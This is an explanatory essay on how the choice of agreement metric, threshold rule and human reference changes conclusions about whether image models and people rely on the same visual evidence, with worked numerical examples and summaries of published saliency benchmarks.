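# How the choice of agreement metric changes conclusions about whether models and people use the same evidence

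## What is compared when a model is said to look where people look

The label from an image classifier or the sentence from a captioning model doesn't show which part of the picture it depended on, so researchers compute a heatmap of how much each location influenced the output or how much attention weight the model placed on it. They compare this *model map* with a *human reference*, a record of the evidence people used in the same image, such as where their eyes rested, what they clicked on or what an expert outlined. When the two match, researchers usually conclude that the model and people use the same evidence. Vision scientists draw that conclusion when they ask whether a network is a good model of human sight. In medicine, the practical concern is that a network can reach a correct diagnosis from something on the film unrelated to the disease.

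The match is reported as one number, which depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model. The researcher picks the human reference, the method that produces the model map, and the *agreement metric*, the formula that turns the two into a score. Many metrics also need a *threshold*, a cut-off above which a heatmap value counts as highlighted. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) treats these choices as a single configuration with five entries: explanation method, reference, metric, whether the metric runs on the raw or the thresholded map, and the threshold itself. The researcher then compares the score with some baseline and averages it over images.

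Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines, using networks trained to detect ten findings, among them fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the human reference. Seven heatmap methods produced the model maps, and the team turned each map into a region with Otsu's method, a standard way to find the cut-off that best separates high values from low ones. They then applied two metrics. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that the region and outline share by the number in either of them. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's highest value falls inside the outline. As a baseline, a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and were scored the same way. Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmap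 methods, scored on average 26.6% below these radiologists on IoU and 29.4% below them on hit rate.

Those two averages are close, but overlap and hits can disagree on a single image. On one film, the map for pleural effusion barely overlapped the outline (IoU 0.078), yet its peak lay inside, which counts as a hit. On another, where radiologists' own outlines were compared, the overlap was high (IoU 0.682) but the most representative point fell outside. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, advises scoring each image before averaging, because pixels from the same image are highly correlated.

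### What the human reference records

An eye tracker records fixations, the places where the gaze pauses. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) used 300 images, each of which 39 observers viewed freely for two seconds. Each observer made four to six fixations per image, which gives roughly two hundred points on each image. To compare these points with a model's heatmap, researchers commonly blur each one with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in this study. One degree is roughly what a person has in focus during a fixation, and it also allows for error in the tracker. The blurred map is a guess at what infinitely many observers would have produced. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that the chosen width of the Gaussian can change scores significantly. Some metrics instead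 use the model map's values at the unblurred fixation points.

Fixations show where people looked, but not why. Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists from the moment a chest X-ray appeared, as they reasoned about it, and until they finished dictating the report. A gaze map from such a session must combine fixations from when the radiologist found the abnormality with fixations from when they ruled something out.

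Clicks can come closer to a judgement about evidence. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, built an online game, ClickMe, in which players saw an image with its category written above it and painted over the parts most informative for recognising that category, while a network tried to name the object from the painted parts alone. The game drew 1,235 players and produced 472,946 maps. Players painted the faces of animals, and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles. To check that these parts mattered, the team flashed partly masked images at other people and asked whether each contained an animal. Accuracy reached its ceiling with only 6% of all pixels visible when those pixels came from the click maps. The Salicon dataset records a different kind of human attention, mouse movements during viewing without a task. With its maps, accuracy reached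 the ceiling only when the whole image was visible.

Other click data are a cheap substitute for eye tracking. In *BubbleView* (2017), participants click on a blurred image to see small parts of it sharply, and the clicks of 10 to 15 people accounted for over 75% of the fixations that other people made in a laboratory. Maps made this way can also omit relevant evidence. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), people sharpened regions of a blurred image to answer a question about it. A participant asked to count the players in a picture of three might uncover two, answer "two" and stop. The human map would then leave out the third player, who is evidence for the correct answer.

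Experts usually mark a finding with a shape. An outline marks the finding's full extent, a bounding box includes some background at the corners, and a point marks only a location. Karagoz and colleagues derived all of these from the same mask, along with a boundary-only version, so that only the format could cause differences in score. Experts also sometimes disagree on the shape. When the REFLACX radiologists drew ellipses around abnormalities on shared films, the average IoU between their ellipses was 0.75 for an enlarged heart. For pulmonary oedema, it was 0.25 in the first round of data collection and 0.36 in the second.

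The kind of human data used as the reference can decide the result before a metric is chosen. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) compared a network's maps with eye movements and with areas that participants selected by hand. The manual selections matched the maps better, although the researchers had expected eye movements to match better because scene context guides both eye movements and the network. The size of the manual selections may partly explain the result, since people selected much larger areas by hand than with their eyes for indoor scenes and landscapes.

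Overlap scores need a definite set of pixels from the human data, called the *evidence region*. An outline supplies this set directly, but with a blurred fixation map or a click map, the researcher has to choose a cut-off for the human map as well as for the model's.

### Where the model map comes from

Most model maps in this literature belong to one of three families. Class activation maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, are sums of the feature maps in a late layer of a convolutional network, each weighted by its contribution to the class score. The layer's grid is coarse, so the result looks like a smooth blob when enlarged to the size of the image. A gradient map shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps are fine-grained and often speckled, with high values along edges.

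Attention weights come from the model's own processing. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models that divide the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. For every word of the caption, the model computes a weight for each of the 196 patches that sets how much the patch contributes. The team averaged the weights over words and enlarged the grid to 256 by 256 pixels. Vision transformers have attention in every layer, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses attention rollout to combine the layers into one map.

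A model often has more than one candidate map. Two of Christian and colleagues' models wrote captions with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, and had a single set of attention weights. The other two used a Transformer with 32 attention heads, each with its own map. For those, the researchers reported the head that best matched human fixations, which they chose by cross-validation. The Transformers still scored lower than the LSTMs, even though this selection favored them.

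The method also affects the map's shape. Karagoz and colleagues ran 15 methods and measured how much of each map's mass lay on the edge of the highlighted area and how scattered its values were. Class activation maps were consistently compact. Gradient methods varied more, and one of them, Integrated Gradients, produced edge-like patterns on some datasets and scattered ones on others. A metric that gives higher scores to compact shapes will therefore tend to favour Grad-CAM, whatever the network has learned.

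### Agreement is not faithfulness

A model map is *faithful* if the locations it highlights are the ones the output depended on. Spatial agreement with people does not show that a map is faithful. Karagoz and colleagues say this about their own scores, and they cite earlier work on heatmap methods that behave like edge detectors. Such methods can score well against human annotations even though their maps hardly change when the network's learned parameters do, which makes the maps weak evidence of what the network learned. They match the human reference because people tend to mark objects, and the maps highlight the objects' edges.

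Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Saporta and colleagues concede that poor localisation might arise because the network relied on the wrong part of the image or because the heatmap method misidentified the part it relied on. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023) concludes that measuring the similarity between human and model maps cannot by itself establish what a lack of similarity means. That takes a different sort of experiment, such as deleting the highlighted pixels and checking whether the output changes. "Aligned" is therefore best taken to mean only that a particular map and a particular reference coincide in space under a particular metric.

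### Four conclusions that a metric can reverse

Changing the metric nearly always changes the score, which matters little in itself because the scales differ. Here, a *reversal* means a change of metric that would also require changing the claim in a paper's abstract. Four kinds of claim can be reversed this way.

The claim **"this model is aligned"** rests on one score that the researcher judges high enough, so it depends on what the score is compared with. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with ClickMe maps and used the average of all the click maps as a control. This average is brightest near the middle and is the same for every image, yet only 42 of the networks beat it. A network in the lower half may have a respectable positive correlation with human clicks and still do worse than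 this control. The claim reverses if, under another metric, the model drops to the level of such a baseline or rises above it.

The claim that model A is more aligned with people than model B depends only on the order of their scores, not on the metric's scale. Christian and colleagues report that their LSTM models reached 81–89% of the agreement between people, and their Transformer models 47–74%. The order held under five additional metrics, which is more checking than most such claims receive. But it reverses when the models are compared on how concentrated their attention is. Human gaze concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of the 196 patches, while the Transformer maps spread over 91 to 148 and the LSTM maps were almost uniform, at about 195.

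The claim that alignment falls as accuracy rises describes a trend across many models, and its best-known source is Fel and colleagues. They made a gradient map for each network and compared it with people's clicks by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pixel values. The best-matching network, DenseNet121, reached 38% of the human level. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. The trade-off appeared again in a second click dataset, Clicktionary, and in a separate experiment on how people categorise partly hidden images. These results are good evidence that the trend isn't a fluke of one reference dataset, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on the metric, because both click comparisons used the same rank correlation on the same kind of gradient map. If newer architectures produce gradient maps with a different texture,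 a metric sensitive to texture would show a trend even if the networks still relied on the same regions.

To test whether a model is as close to people as people are to each other, researchers divide the model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other (the *human ceiling*). Both depend on the metric, and changing it may affect them differently. In Saporta and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM significantly outperformed the radiologists on IoU for two of the ten findings, and for one of them, consolidation, by 56.1%. On hit rate, it did not significantly outperform them for any finding. A paper about consolidation alone could therefore have concluded that Grad-CAM outperforms radiologists if it used IoU, but not if it used hit rate.

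People who build models of eye movements have known for some time that their metrics disagree. Bylinskii and colleagues show eight metrics ranking different models first for the same image, and trace the disagreement to how each metric treats misses, false alarms and the bias towards the image centre. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) shows that no single map can perform well under all of the common metrics, and proposes that a model produce a separate map for each one. This works for a model built only to predict fixations. But if a researcher reshapes a classifier's heatmap to suit the metric, it is no longer clear what it shows about the classifier.

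### Counting pixels

After thresholding, every pixel is either highlighted or not, and it lies either inside the evidence region or outside it. That leaves four possibilities:

| | Inside the evidence region | Outside the evidence region |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted** | true positive | false positive |
| **Not highlighted** | false negative | true negative |

Overlap scores are calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These terms come from diagnostic testing, where "false" means that the test result is wrong. For a model map, "false" means only that the map and the human reference disagree, so a false positive may be a pixel that the network used but no person would have.

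Medical image segmentation, in which software traces the outlines of tumours or cells, has the most systematic account of how such formulas mislead. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) lists 37 sources of pitfalls, gathered from public suggestions and from a Delphi process with 62 experts, a series of surveys that repeats until the participants converge. Some pitfalls arise from treating one kind of task as another, some from a metric that does not suit the data (very small structures, for example), and some from applying a reasonable metric badly. Metrics Reloaded, the companion work, turns the catalogue into advice on which metric to use. Both deal with tasks in which each pixel, object or image belongs to a category, and in which an annotation supplies the right answer, even if an imperfect one. A thresholded model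 map meets the first condition, so the arithmetic of the failures carries over unchanged, but a raw heatmap has no categories until someone imposes a cut-off. Neither meets the second condition, because a radiologist's outline shows where the tumour is, not what the network used. The catalogue is therefore a reliable guide to how a score will behave, but a much less reliable guide to which score to use in a study of alignment.

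### Two maps of one image

Suppose a person marks an evidence region 10 rows high and 20 columns wide in an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The region covers 200 pixels, or 2% of the image. Two models each produce a map, thresholded so that every pixel is either highlighted or not. Map A highlights only the left half of the region, which is 100 pixels. Map B highlights a rectangle of 20 rows by 25 columns, or 500 pixels, that contains the whole region.

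| Pixels | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 100 | 200 |
| False positives | 0 | 300 |
| False negatives | 100 | 0 |
| True negatives | 9,800 | 9,500 |

Map A highlights only evidence but misses half of it. Map B highlights all of the evidence, but three of every five pixels it highlights are background. A radiologist worried that a model relies on the wrong part of the film would probably prefer A, and one worried about overlooked disease might well prefer B. Which map agrees better with the person who marked the region?

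## Choosing the threshold that turns a heatmap into a region

Map A lies inside Map B, so a single heatmap could produce both. If the heatmap's values are highest in the left half of the evidence region and a little lower across the rest of B's rectangle, a high threshold gives A and a low one gives B. A preference for A over B would then reflect the choice of threshold rather than a difference between models. Researchers use several rules to set the threshold.

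### Two heatmaps with the same centre

One common rule highlights every pixel whose value is at least a fixed fraction *t* of the map's maximum. Suppose that the evidence region is a disc with a radius of 10 pixels, and that two heatmaps both peak at its centre. Their values fall away as a Gaussian, with a standard deviation (sigma, σ) of 6 pixels in the narrow map and 12 in the wide one. At a distance *r* from the centre, the value as a share of the maximum is exp(−*r*²/2σ²). Setting this equal to *t* and taking logarithms gives the edge of the highlighted region:

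*r*² = 2σ² ln(1/*t*)

The highlighted region is therefore also a disc. When two discs share a centre, the smaller lies inside the larger, so their IoU is the smaller squared radius divided by the larger. The evidence region has a squared radius of 100. At a threshold of 20% of the maximum, ln(1/*t*) is 1.61, and the squared radii are 116 for the narrow map and 464 for the wide one. The IoUs are 0.86 and 0.22. At 80%, ln(1/*t*) is 0.22, the squared radii are 16 and 64, and the IoUs are 0.16 and 0.64.

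A study that set the threshold at 20% of the maximum would find that the narrow map agrees with people about four times as well as the wide one, and a study that used 80% would find the opposite. The order switches at almost exactly 50%, where both maps score 0.50. Doubling sigma quadruples the highlighted area at every threshold, so low thresholds favour maps with a steep peak and high thresholds favour broad ones. Using a fixed fraction of the maximum is fair only if that fraction means the same degree of importance in every map, which heatmap methods don't guarantee.

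Researchers often choose the fraction by eye. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) uses 45% for radar images because the resulting boxes looked satisfactory. At 30% the box included too much background, and at higher thresholds it covered only part of the object. The best of three thresholds also varied from image to image.

Even "a fraction of the maximum" is ambiguous. Some researchers divide each map by its maximum, while others first shift the map so that its lowest value is zero. If a map has a peak of 1, a background of 0 and a single stray pixel at −1, shifting and rescaling it puts the background at 0.5, and a 20% threshold then highlights nearly the whole image. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that many class activation maps contain regions of very low values, which made the best threshold for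 those images different from the best one for the rest.

### The same maps under other rules

The table gives the IoU of both maps under each rule. Where image size matters, the image is 100 by 100 pixels with the disc in the middle.

| Rule | Narrow map | Wide map |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the maximum | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 50% of the maximum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% of the maximum | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Top 5% of pixels | 0.63 | 0.63 |
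| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Best threshold for each map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.46 | 0.42 |

A **top-k** rule highlights a fixed share of the pixels, whatever their values. In both maps the values fall with distance from the centre, so both rank the pixels in the same order, and the rule selects the same region from each, whether the share is 5% or any other. This removes any information about how concentrated each map is. That doesn't matter if the question is which places the model ranks highest, but it rules out a comparison like Christian and colleagues', of how many patches people and models spread their attention over. The rule also highlights 5% of a nearly flat map, where the order of the pixels may be noise. Finally, it fixes the size of the region in advance. The disc fills 3.1% of the image, so no map can score above 0.63 here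 when the rule highlights 5%.

Another rule sets the threshold at the **mean plus one standard deviation** of the map's values. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) notes that an earlier study of alignment used this rule, but takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest values instead, which is closer to how people see a coloured heatmap. The mean-based threshold adapts to each map, but it depends on how much empty background surrounds the peak. In the example, it is 13% of the maximum for the narrow map and 28% for the wide one. Adding a blank margin that doubles the image's width and height lowers the narrow map's threshold from 13% to 6% and its IoU from 0.67 to 0.49, although nothing inside the original frame has changed.

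Researchers can also pick the threshold that scores best on **validation data**, a set of annotated images kept separate from the test images. In the example, the best thresholds are 25% for the narrow map and 71% for the wide one, and both maps then match the disc perfectly. This removes the advantage that a fixed fraction gives to one shape of map. All the images must share the threshold, so the method works well for a model whose maps have similar value distributions across images and less well for one whose maps vary.

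The best threshold also depends on the metric. *Affordance2Action* (2026), a study of heatmaps that show a robot where to act on an object, tried six thresholds on one set of maps. A threshold of 0.1 gave the highest IoU averaged over images, 0.2 gave the highest IoU with all pixels pooled, and 0.3 gave the best success rate averaged over increasingly strict IoU requirements. Scores differed little among those three thresholds, but IoU averaged over images fell from 28% at 0.1 to 16% at 0.9.

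Even after tuning, the type of threshold rule can change which heatmap method ranks first. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) compared methods under three rules: a fraction of the maximum, a multiple of the mean, and the smallest set of pixels that holds a given share of the map's total. It used the setting that worked best for each method on held-out images. The paper's own method ranked first under the fraction of the maximum, but excitation backprop ranked first under the other two rules.

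Finally, some researchers **average the IoU over all thresholds**. This avoids picking one, but the result still depends on the scale of the map's values, because equal steps in value get equal weight. Squaring every value in the wide map leaves its peak in place and its pixels in the same order, yet it raises its average IoU from 0.42 to 0.48, above the narrow map's 0.46. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold, the best threshold and an average over thresholds measure different things, namely how well a map does at one setting, at its best setting and across settings. If a paper reports only "IoU", readers can't tell which of these it measured.

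### Rankings that change on real images

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven heatmap methods on 500 images of skin lesions, using one network and lesion outlines as the human reference. XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image, had the highest IoU at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 (0.278 and 0.233). At 0.7 its IoU dropped to 0.148, and LIME's was highest at 0.157. LIME also works on whole segments, and its IoU was the same at all three thresholds, so it rose from fourth to second to first only because other methods' scores fell.

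Aksoy writes that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but that figure is the change in one method's score relative to its own all-threshold score. The method, plain Integrated Gradients, came last at all three thresholds, so its rank never changed. The change at the top of the ranking is better evidence that the threshold matters. Aksoy recommends comparing methods by the area under the curve of IoU against threshold, where XRAI leads LIME by 31%. The area covers thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and is not divided by the width of that range, so every method's score is about 10% below its true average, but their order is unaffected.

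*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared a new heatmap method, PACE, with class activation mapping (CAM), using 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings on chest X-rays. At the usual threshold, half of each map's range, CAM's boxes typically covered 5.9 times the area of the radiologists' boxes, and PACE's covered 1.4 times. When a box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5, CAM got 14.1% right and PACE 9.7%. Raising CAM's threshold to 0.75 of the range shrank its boxes to about the size of PACE's and lowered its accuracy to 5.9%, below PACE's. When an IoU of 0.1 was enough, PACE led at both CAM thresholds, but raising CAM's threshold reduced that lead from 10.8 percentage points to 5.0.

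Qiu does not say which comparison is right. Settling this would take annotated images beyond the 984 test boxes, and the benchmark has none. The study also shows that a threshold may not be enough to define a region, because the highlighted pixels often form several patches. A box can enclose the largest patch, the patch containing the map's peak, or all of them. PACE's accuracy at the looser requirement was 63.6%, 42.0% and 44.0% under these three rules, while CAM's varied by only 2.1 points. PACE beat CAM only when the box enclosed the largest patch.

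### The re-evaluation of object localisation

The best-known case of thresholds misleading a field comes from weakly supervised object localisation, where researchers train a network on image labels alone, turn its heatmap into a box, and compare that with a box a person drew around the object. CAM set the baseline in 2016. Over the next three years, newer methods raised the reported share of images with both the label and the box correct from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

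Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, concluded that most of this progress was illusory. They retrained CAM and five successors published from 2017 to 2019, using three network architectures and three datasets. For each method, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings, chose among them using the same small set of annotated images, and used the test images only for the final score.

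They also replaced scoring at a fixed threshold with two measures. **MaxBoxAcc** draws a box around the largest highlighted patch in each image and computes the share of images where the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the human one. It repeats this at every threshold and keeps the highest share, so each method is scored at the single threshold that works best for it across all images. **PxAP** is for datasets with outlines. It pools the pixels of all images and computes precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the object) and recall (the share of the object's pixels that are highlighted) at each threshold. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, also known as average precision.

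In the extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), CAM averaged 64.5 over all datasets and architectures, and its five successors scored between 0.5 and 3.7 points lower. Some successors beat CAM on particular combinations of dataset and architecture, such as Hide-and-Seek by 3.5 points on birds with a ResNet-50 network, but none did so consistently. Both measures still depend on how each map is rescaled, because they apply one threshold scale to all images. When Choe and colleagues divided each map by its maximum without first shifting its minimum to zero, one successor, CutMix, scored 0.2 points higher than CAM, but the conclusion did not change.

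Two faults had inflated the earlier results. First, papers had mostly kept CAM's 20% threshold or something close to it, while several of the new methods made the heatmap spread over more of the object. Hide-and-Seek does this by hiding random patches of the training images, and ACoL by erasing the highest-scoring areas so that the network has to use others. A broader map gives a different box at a fixed threshold, as in the Gaussian example, even if its best possible box is no better. Second, some researchers had chosen hyperparameters by their test results, which makes a score too optimistic under any metric because the best of many attempts is partly luck.

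Choe and colleagues corrected both faults at once. They also equalised the training budgets and stopped scoring whether the label was correct, so their results can't show how much each fault contributed. MaxBoxAcc also picks its threshold using the test boxes. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object to this because anyone using such a model on new images would have no boxes to pick a threshold with. Their experiments make it possible to separate the two effects. The table gives percentage accuracy on the bird photographs for four methods on ResNet-50, with person-drawn boxes as the validation data.

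| Method | Settings and threshold from test data | Settings from validation, threshold from test data | Both from validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 70.4 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 75.9 | 75.5 | 74.7 |
| ACoL | 74.6 | 74.6 | 73.5 |
| ADL | 76.6 | 75.8 | 72.7 |

Choosing the settings on validation data lowers scores by at most 0.8 points. Choosing the threshold on validation data too lowers them by another 0.8 to 3.1 points and moves ADL from first place to third. On ImageNet, the same change of threshold lowers these methods' scores by no more than about 0.2 points. Picking the threshold on test data therefore introduces modest error when good validation boxes exist, though it can still change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

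A badly chosen threshold is much worse. Murtaza and colleagues also chose thresholds using software-generated validation boxes. With one generator, whose boxes matched the human ones poorly, CAM's accuracy on birds was 28.0%, compared with 69.9% when the threshold came from the test boxes. With two better generators, the loss was less than one point. Otsu's method, which Saporta and colleagues used for their radiology comparison, needs no boxes, but it gave low accuracy on these classifiers' maps. On maps from CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs, it came within 1.4 points of the best of 1,000 thresholds.

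The 2024 results also qualify the verdict that the methods of 2017 to 2019 brought "no clear improvement" over CAM. With every choice made on validation data, Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL beat CAM by 3.5 to 5.5 points on birds, but only ADL beat it on ImageNet, by 1.3 points. The verdict holds better as an average over datasets and architectures than for each dataset. It is also out of date. SAT, a transformer method from 2023, reached 90.9% on birds and 69.5% on ImageNet, compared with CAM's 69.2% and 63.9%, although part of that gain may come from the newer network.

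Tuning the threshold to human boxes is legitimate in object localisation, where the aim is to find the object. In a study of whether a model and people use the same evidence, it makes the model's region as similar to the human one as the heatmap allows, so the score is an upper limit on agreement. *AutoThreshold* (2026), a segmentation paper, likewise reports thresholds chosen with the correct answer only as an ideal for comparison.

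### Single thresholds in recent medical papers

Many papers still report overlap at one threshold. In *LMeRAN*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect 14 chest diseases and compared its attention maps with annotated lesions, counting every pixel with an attention value above 0.4 as highlighted. They tested how sensitive the network's accuracy was to the weight of its attention component, the number of attention heads and the share of labels hidden during training. They did not vary the 0.4 threshold, yet they cite the IoU as confirmation that the network extracts valid and reliable features.

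*BrainFusionNet*, a brain tumour classifier, thresholds its Grad-CAM maps at 40% of their maximum, and the resulting regions have an average IoU of 0.70 with the tumour outlines. No single threshold seems to suit every slice. In one slice, the region covers 99% of the tumour, but 35% of the region lies outside it, so a higher threshold would probably help. In another, the region covers 84% of the tumour and only 11% of the region lies outside, so a higher threshold would miss more of the tumour.

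The standard benchmark for chest X-rays applies two fixed thresholds, at about 24% and 71% of the heatmap's scale. *CLARiTy* (2025) points out that neither is calibrated to the model or the data, and instead uses annotated validation images to fit five box-drawing parameters for each finding. This removes the arbitrary threshold, but a comparison with a method that wasn't fitted this way would partly measure the effect of the fitting.

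*TALON*, a network that outlines lymph nodes in breast scans, uses a top-k rule that counts the highest 20% of pixels in each slice as highlighted. If a node filled 2% of a slice, its IoU could not exceed 0.10 even if the highlighted region covered the whole node. The evaluation also includes whether the map's peak falls inside the node and how much of the map's total lies there, neither of which needs a threshold.

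## Overlap and peak scores, and the size of the evidence

After using a threshold to turn a heatmap into a region, researchers usually score the region with one of four formulas. TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels.

- IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The two maps of the running example score as follows:

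| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dice | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Map A agrees better with the person by every score except recall. IoU depends only on precision and recall (1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1), and swapping their values doesn't change it. Map A, which leaves out some of the evidence, therefore gets the same IoU of 0.50 as a map that covers the whole evidence region plus an equal area of irrelevant background.

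IoU drops more when pixels are left out than when the same number are wrongly added. If the evidence covers 200 pixels, leaving out 100 of them gives 0.50, while including all 200 plus 100 background pixels gives 0.67. Reinke and colleagues list this asymmetry as a pitfall because in radiotherapy it can matter a great deal whether software draws a tumour too large or too small. They also show that a metric's name doesn't always match its formula. A 2018 challenge on outlining cells used "precision" for TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is IoU, and influential later papers copied this usage.

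### Why Dice is no check on IoU

Let *I* be the number of pixels that two regions share and *U* the number in either. The sizes of the regions add up to *U* + *I*, because the sum counts the shared pixels twice. Dice is twice the shared pixels divided by that sum:

Dice = 2*I* / (*U* + *I*) = 2(*I*/*U*) / (1 + *I*/*U*) = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

Dice rises whenever IoU rises, so on a single image the map with the higher IoU always has the higher Dice. A paper that reports both is reporting the same measurement on two scales. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the formulas for converting each score to the other. The later catalogue warns against combining the two in a ranking, and mentions that three of 138 biomedical competitions had unknowingly ranked their entries on two versions of the same metric.

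Mean IoU and mean Dice over several images can rank models differently, however, because Dice shrinks differences between high IoU scores and enlarges differences between low ones. Suppose one model scores an IoU of 0.50 on both of two images, and another scores 1.00 and 0.10. The second model has the higher mean IoU (0.55 against 0.50), but the first has the higher mean Dice (0.67 against 0.59). Such a disagreement reflects how evenly each model performs across images and adds no independent evidence about where the models look.

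### Scores without a threshold

The hit rate that Saporta and colleagues reported is better known as the pointing game. A map scores 1 if its highest pixel lies in the evidence region and 0 if it doesn't. Map A must score 1, since everything it highlights is evidence. Map B also scores 1 if its highest pixel lies in that region, however much background it highlights.

The *energy share* is the sum of the map's values inside the evidence region divided by their sum over the whole image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls it relevance mass accuracy, and *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) calls it the energy game. If every highlighted pixel had the same value and every other pixel were zero, the energy share would equal precision, so A would score 1.00 and B 0.40. Like precision, it does not penalize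 a map for missing part of the evidence, so a map with one bright pixel inside the evidence region and zeros everywhere else gets a perfect score.

The energy share doesn't require a threshold, but it depends on the scale of the map's values. The narrow Gaussian heatmap from the threshold example has 75% of its energy inside the disc, and the wide one has 29%. Squaring every value raises these to 94% and 50%. This matters in practice because a heatmap often has three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, which have to be merged. CLEVR-XAI tried ten ways of merging them, and the versions that squared the values gave the best energy shares.

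A few extreme pixels can also dominate the sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) considered using the energy share to compare methods on ImageNet but rejected it because a few very high values made plain gradient maps rank best for one network.

### One pixel on a small region

If a square of side *n* is shifted sideways by one pixel, it shares *n* − 1 columns with the original and the two together cover *n* + 1, so their IoU is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). A 3 by 3 square scores 0.50 and a 30 by 30 square scores 0.94, because the same one-pixel error affects a third of the small square's columns and a thirtieth of the large one's. The number of boundary pixels grows in proportion to a region's width and the number of interior pixels in proportion to the square of the width, so differences in outline change overlap scores much more for small regions than for large ones.

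People's outlines of the same structure vary by at least a pixel or so. Reinke and colleagues give an example in which two annotators' outlines of a small structure differ only slightly at the edge, but their Dice score is just 0.7 and their IoU is 0.54. A model map can't reasonably be expected to score much higher than that against either outline. If the structure were ten times as wide and the outlines differed by the same number of pixels, the score would be close to 1.

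A mean over images therefore depends on both how well the maps match and how large the evidence is. A model whose maps miss by the same distance in two datasets can have a different mean IoU in each if the evidence is larger in one. Within one dataset, a model can look worse on nodules than on enlarged hearts just because nodules are smaller.

### The ceiling set by a coarse map

When a highlighted region is larger than the evidence, as in the lymph node example, its IoU can be at most the evidence's area divided by the region's area. A region that covers 10% of the image scores at most 0.10 on evidence that covers 1%. It still counts as a hit in the pointing game whenever its peak lands on the evidence.

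Class activation maps often produce blobs of about this size. A network such as ResNet-18 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid in its last convolutional layer, so each cell covers 2% of the image and a five-cell blob covers 10%. A lesion covering 1% of the image is half the size of a cell. Raising the threshold shrinks the blob and raises the highest possible overlap score, but it doesn't show where in the cell the lesion lies.

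Evidence smaller than a grid cell can also lower scores in the pointing game. Enlarging the grid by linear interpolation puts the map's peak at the centre of a cell. A randomly placed square lesion with half a cell's area includes a cell's centre only about half the time. Even if a network used only the lesion and its map always peaked in the nearest cell, the map would miss about half the lesions in the pointing game and score poorly on IoU for nearly all of them.

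Models may therefore appear to look in the wrong place for small lesions only because the heatmaps are coarse. Saporta and colleagues reported worse localisation for smaller findings in their chest X-ray benchmark. To separate the two explanations, researchers can reduce the experts' outlines to the heatmaps' grid, enlarge them again, threshold them by the same rule and score them against the originals. The result is the score that a perfectly placed map of that resolution would get, and only a shortfall from it is evidence about where the models look.

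CLEVR-XAI gives some idea of how large the effect is. Its questions are about computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. In the simpler of its two sets, with 39,761 questions, the answer depends on a single object whose exact outline is known. On average, Grad-CAM placed 9% of its energy on that object, the lowest share among the 11 methods compared. Its share rose to 29% on questions whose object covered at least 1,000 pixels. The share for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network to individual pixels, rose only from 85% to 91%.

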